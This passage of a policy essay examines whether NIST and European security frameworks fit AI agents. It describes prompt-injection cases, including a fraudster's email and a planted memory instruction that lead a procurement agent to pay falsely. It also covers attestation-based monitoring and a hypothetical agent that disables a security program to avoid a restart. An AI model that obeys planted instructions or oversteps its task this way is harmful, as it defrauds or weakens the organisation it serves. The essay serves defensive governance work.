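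| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Two people judge the action separately | An approver may be another agent, and one text may mislead both | Several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and a person must also approve high-stakes ones (joint guidance) |
| SI-10(3), predictable behaviour | Software can recognise invalid input and respond in a documented way | A perfectly valid email can contain an attack | Treat all outside content as untrusted, and check sensitive actions before they run (NIST's essay) |
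| Zero trust, SP 800-207 | A requester with a valid identity and permission is acting for itself | A hijacked agent has both, but serves the attacker | Check each action in context and monitor the agent's behaviour (NIST's essay) |
| SSDF | A release will behave as it did in testing | Identical prompts can lead to different actions | Keep evaluating the agent, and be able to return to an earlier version (joint guidance) |
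| CSF, respond function | An incident involves somebody acting without authority | An authorised agent can cause the harm | Prepare response plans for prompt injection and for unintended autonomous actions (NIST's essay) |

The assumption behind SI-10(3) works well for a payment form, which can reject a word typed into the amount field, but a fraudster's email to the procurement agent contains no such error. NIST's outline makes a similar assumption in its advice on SI-3(8), which covers detecting unauthorised commands. It suggests searching a model's input for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This is reasonable for sensor readings, one of the outline's two examples, because they have a fixed format. The other example is a system that scans job applicants' CVs, the kind of tool the UK's National Cyber Security Centre used to explain why prompt injection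 differs from SQL injection. The advice may do little harm for a conventional predictive model that only scores CVs, because it can't carry out a command hidden in one. The same advice would mislead organisations if NIST repeated it for agents.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attestation is All You Need* that zero trust is necessary but insufficient, because it checks who is making a request, not whether an agent is keeping to its task. They built a system for supercomputers that compares an agent's actions with declared limits on files, network destinations, tools, running time and data sharing. If the agent exceeds a limit, the system can slow it down, suspend it or shut it off. In their experiments, it detected all four kinds of attack and raised no false alarms on ordinary work. The declared limits alone detected 75% of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to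 100%. The 75% figure is the better guide to how the system would handle new attacks because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, attackers can disguise known patterns.

This departs from zero trust less than it seems to, because SP 800-207 already allows organisations to consider behaviour when they grant access. Like other rules in code, declared limits could stop the procurement agent from contacting an unknown server, but not from paying an approved vendor for goods that never arrived.

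The SSDF's assumption about releases affects what a team treats as a change. In its outline, NIST warns that a minor configuration change could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and extends CM-4, the control on analysing the impact of changes, to cover that behaviour. The same applies to agents. If a company reviews every change to the procurement agent's code but lets a provider replace the model without notice, it could miss the change with the largest effect on payments.

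An organisation's incident response plans depend on what it counts as an incident. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) surveys more than 80 replies to NIST's request for information about agents. Anthropic and Microsoft both object that the definitions in FISMA, the main US law on federal information security, and in NIST's incident response guide don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. FISMA's definition covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", which may exclude an agent that deletes a live database using its own valid permissions. But it also covers violations of security and acceptable-use policies, so a federal agency could close much of the gap by writing a policy on what its agents may not do.

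### Where the work stands

| Document | Latest stage | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Revision 5, with later updates | US federal agencies |
| SP 800-53 overlays for agents | Planned, with no draft listed on 20 October 2026 | Nobody yet |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft of December 2025 | Nobody |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | V2.1.1, the version linked in the joint guidance | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
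| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | In law but not yet applicable | Mainly providers, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

An overlay adjusts the SP 800-53 catalogue for one kind of system. It can select controls, reword them or fill in details the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for flaws. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including single agents and several agents working together. The project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, has only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline for predictive AI.

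NIST had intended to issue its first two drafts by the end of June. It planned to cover agents last, after predictive AI, generative AI and AI developers, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. An organisation deploying an agent now can't wait for the overlay, so it has to adapt the catalogue on its own.

Applying the predictive AI overlay to an agent takes some care, because the outline assumes that an organisation already applies the moderate baseline. Dual authorisation, AC-3(2), is neither in that baseline nor among the controls NIST proposes to add for predictive AI. It matters less for a system that mainly forecasts when a machine will fail than for an agent that can make payments. A company that followed the baseline and used the predictive overlay for its procurement agent could end up with no second approver for payments.

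The Cyber AI Profile is further along but also unfinished. NIST planned to release the next draft in 2026, but the project's page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary draft. Some commenters wanted a separate section on agents, while others wanted agent examples throughout or only in selected parts.

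NIST prefers to add agent advice only to the parts of the CSF where agents make a significant difference. It argues that a separate section would be harder to keep consistent with the rest and to apply in practice. This suits a security team that already works through the CSF line by line, but a finance manager who has bought one agent has to find the relevant lines among those on other kinds of AI. An index of the agent advice would help without changing the structure.

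The essay gives examples of what the additions might contain. Under "govern", an organisation would set transaction limits and decide which actions need a person's approval. Under "identify", it would list every tool and outside service that its agents can reach. Under "recover", it would reissue an agent's credentials after an incident, retest the agent's behaviour and confirm that the fix worked before letting it resume. Recovery needs particular attention with agents because a backup could restore the attack too. If the procurement agent's backed-up memory still contains a planted instruction, restoring it could lead to the same fraudulent payment.

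Commenters also disagreed about when older practices are enough. The draft uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" where NIST found nothing specific to AI. An earlier NIST *Discussion Essay* (2026), for a meeting in April, gives encryption as an example, which works the same way for a model's weights as for other stored data. Some commenters found the phrase ambiguous and feared it would hide requirements specific to AI.

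NIST now prefers the wording "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This wording is more cautious, since failing to identify a problem doesn't prove that there isn't one. But NIST's preferred definition of it still says that existing cybersecurity activities "are sufficient for AI systems", so readers could mistake a gap in NIST's knowledge for an assurance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* points to one such gap, the new demands that agents place on identity management, which the draft doesn't address.

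NIST also started a wider programme in early 2026. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes meetings, studies of gaps in existing standards, and voluntary guidelines to inform standards that industry will write. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects the work to cover security controls, identity, testing and how agents from different companies communicate. The initiative isn't itself a standard that a company could comply with.

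In Europe, ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It then developed them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The requirements apply to AI models and systems in general, from design to disposal. A company could use them to check how its supplier protects a model, but would need more specific advice on matters such as delegation between agents.

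### What is binding

US federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53 controls to their information systems, except national security systems. Private companies generally don't have to, unless a contract or regulator requires it. The joint guidance, the CSF and the planned guidelines for agents are voluntary.

Voluntary standards can still have legal and commercial effects. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a published NIST standard to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases and to appear in government purchasing rules and insurance terms. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) makes a similar prediction about the Cyber AI Profile. Law firms have an interest in persuading clients to prepare early, but these forecasts are plausible because a court deciding whether a company was careless needs some account of what a careful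 company would have done. A finished standard would be better evidence of this than a preliminary draft that NIST is still changing.

If voluntary standards do have this effect, the choice of design matters commercially. Several companies that replied to NIST want their own approach to agent identity to become the foundation. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that the company whose design NIST adopts could gain a lasting advantage, because others would have to build around it. ACT, a trade association for app developers, was also concerned that guidance written with the largest technology companies in mind could shut out small developers.

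The EU AI Act creates legal duties, but only for some systems. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but its wording is broad enough to cover it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

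An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in some products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A company that sells an agent for ranking job candidates should plan for the earlier date. Following EN 304 223 wouldn't by itself establish compliance, because a standard creates a presumption of compliance with the Act only after the European Commission lists it for that purpose in the EU's Official Journal.

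### Whether agents need a separate discipline

The joint guidance argues for keeping AI security within existing frameworks. AI systems run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and connect to other digital services, so they face many of the same threats as other IT. An organisation that manages AI and other IT risks together can apply principles that already work and govern all its systems consistently. The Vercel breach supports this view because it involved two familiar problems, a stolen token and an overly broad grant of access, even though the token belonged to an AI product.

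Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that most existing frameworks assume a program follows a fixed path, keeps no memory between tasks, works within clear boundaries and faces identifiable attacks. None of these assumptions holds for a group of agents that share memory and pass work to each other. ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a report on a discussion about US federal agencies, similarly describes AI systems as "not simply tools that execute predefined logic".

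Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure the gap by scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The frameworks averaged 1.23 on a three-point scale for threats from unpredictable behaviour, the lowest score of any category, where the researchers had expected at least 2. This fits their argument, but a language model generated the first list of threats and was instructed to explain why each differed from those facing single models. The list is therefore weighted towards problems that older frameworks were unlikely to cover. The percentages are also hard to interpret. OWASP's work on agents gets 65.3% coverage overall, yet they also write that no framework covers a majority of any category, and both can't be true if "coverage" means the share of threats addressed.

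The two camps overlap, though. Most organisations that replied to NIST wanted it to extend its existing frameworks, and many of them also described agents as fundamentally different from earlier software. NIST has taken both positions too. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) quotes NIST's concept paper as saying that AI brings risks "distinct from traditional software", while the project's page recommends managing them with methods similar to those for any software. The joint guidance concedes that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. The camps still disagree about how much the old controls fail to cover.

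The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* raises another objection, warning that frameworks which rarely change will struggle to keep up with agents. The unfinished overlays support this criticism, but a new discipline would also need documents, reviewers and agreement between agencies, and would have to start from scratch.

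### A test on least privilege

Properly applied, the least-privilege control AC-6 would have stopped the update agent in the joint guidance from deleting firewall logs at an insider's request, because installing patches doesn't require permission to delete logs. The older control is enough in this case, whether or not the program contains a language model.

Suppose the organisation also tells the agent to keep its servers running, and the agent switches off a security program because updating it would force a restart. AC-6 would allow this, because the agent needs permission to stop security programs for a few minutes when installing some patches. This supports the critics, because the agent had the right access but made a bad decision about how to use it.

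A defender of the existing frameworks could answer that a human administrator might do the same, and that SP 800-53 has other controls for this. CM-3 requires an organisation to review and approve proposed changes to a system before anyone makes them. CM-4(1) requires it to analyse changes in a separate test environment first. If the agent had to submit its plan to switch off the program, a reviewer could reject it. Many of the catalogue's controls exist because people make mistakes and sometimes act in bad faith, so it was never only about predictable software.

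However, CM-4(1) works less well for an agent than for an ordinary update. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may act differently even when their prompts appear identical. If the agent switched off the security program in one run out of 50, a single test would miss the problem 98% of the time. With 100 independent runs, the organisation would have about an 87% chance of seeing it, provided the test conditions matched real ones.

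Researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs systems that are between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. To show 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, an organisation would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, and for 99.999% it would need about 300,000. The result would cover only accidental failures under the tested conditions, not failures caused by an attacker who searches for inputs that trigger them.

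The test supports keeping agents within the existing frameworks, but it also shows that the old controls can't all be applied unchanged. AC-6 needs no new principle, but CM-4(1) needs a rule for how many times to repeat a test and when to start testing again, for example after a provider replaces the model. In its January outline, NIST asked reviewers whether the overlays should include controls that SP 800-53 lacks, so it could add such a rule without creating a separate framework for agents.
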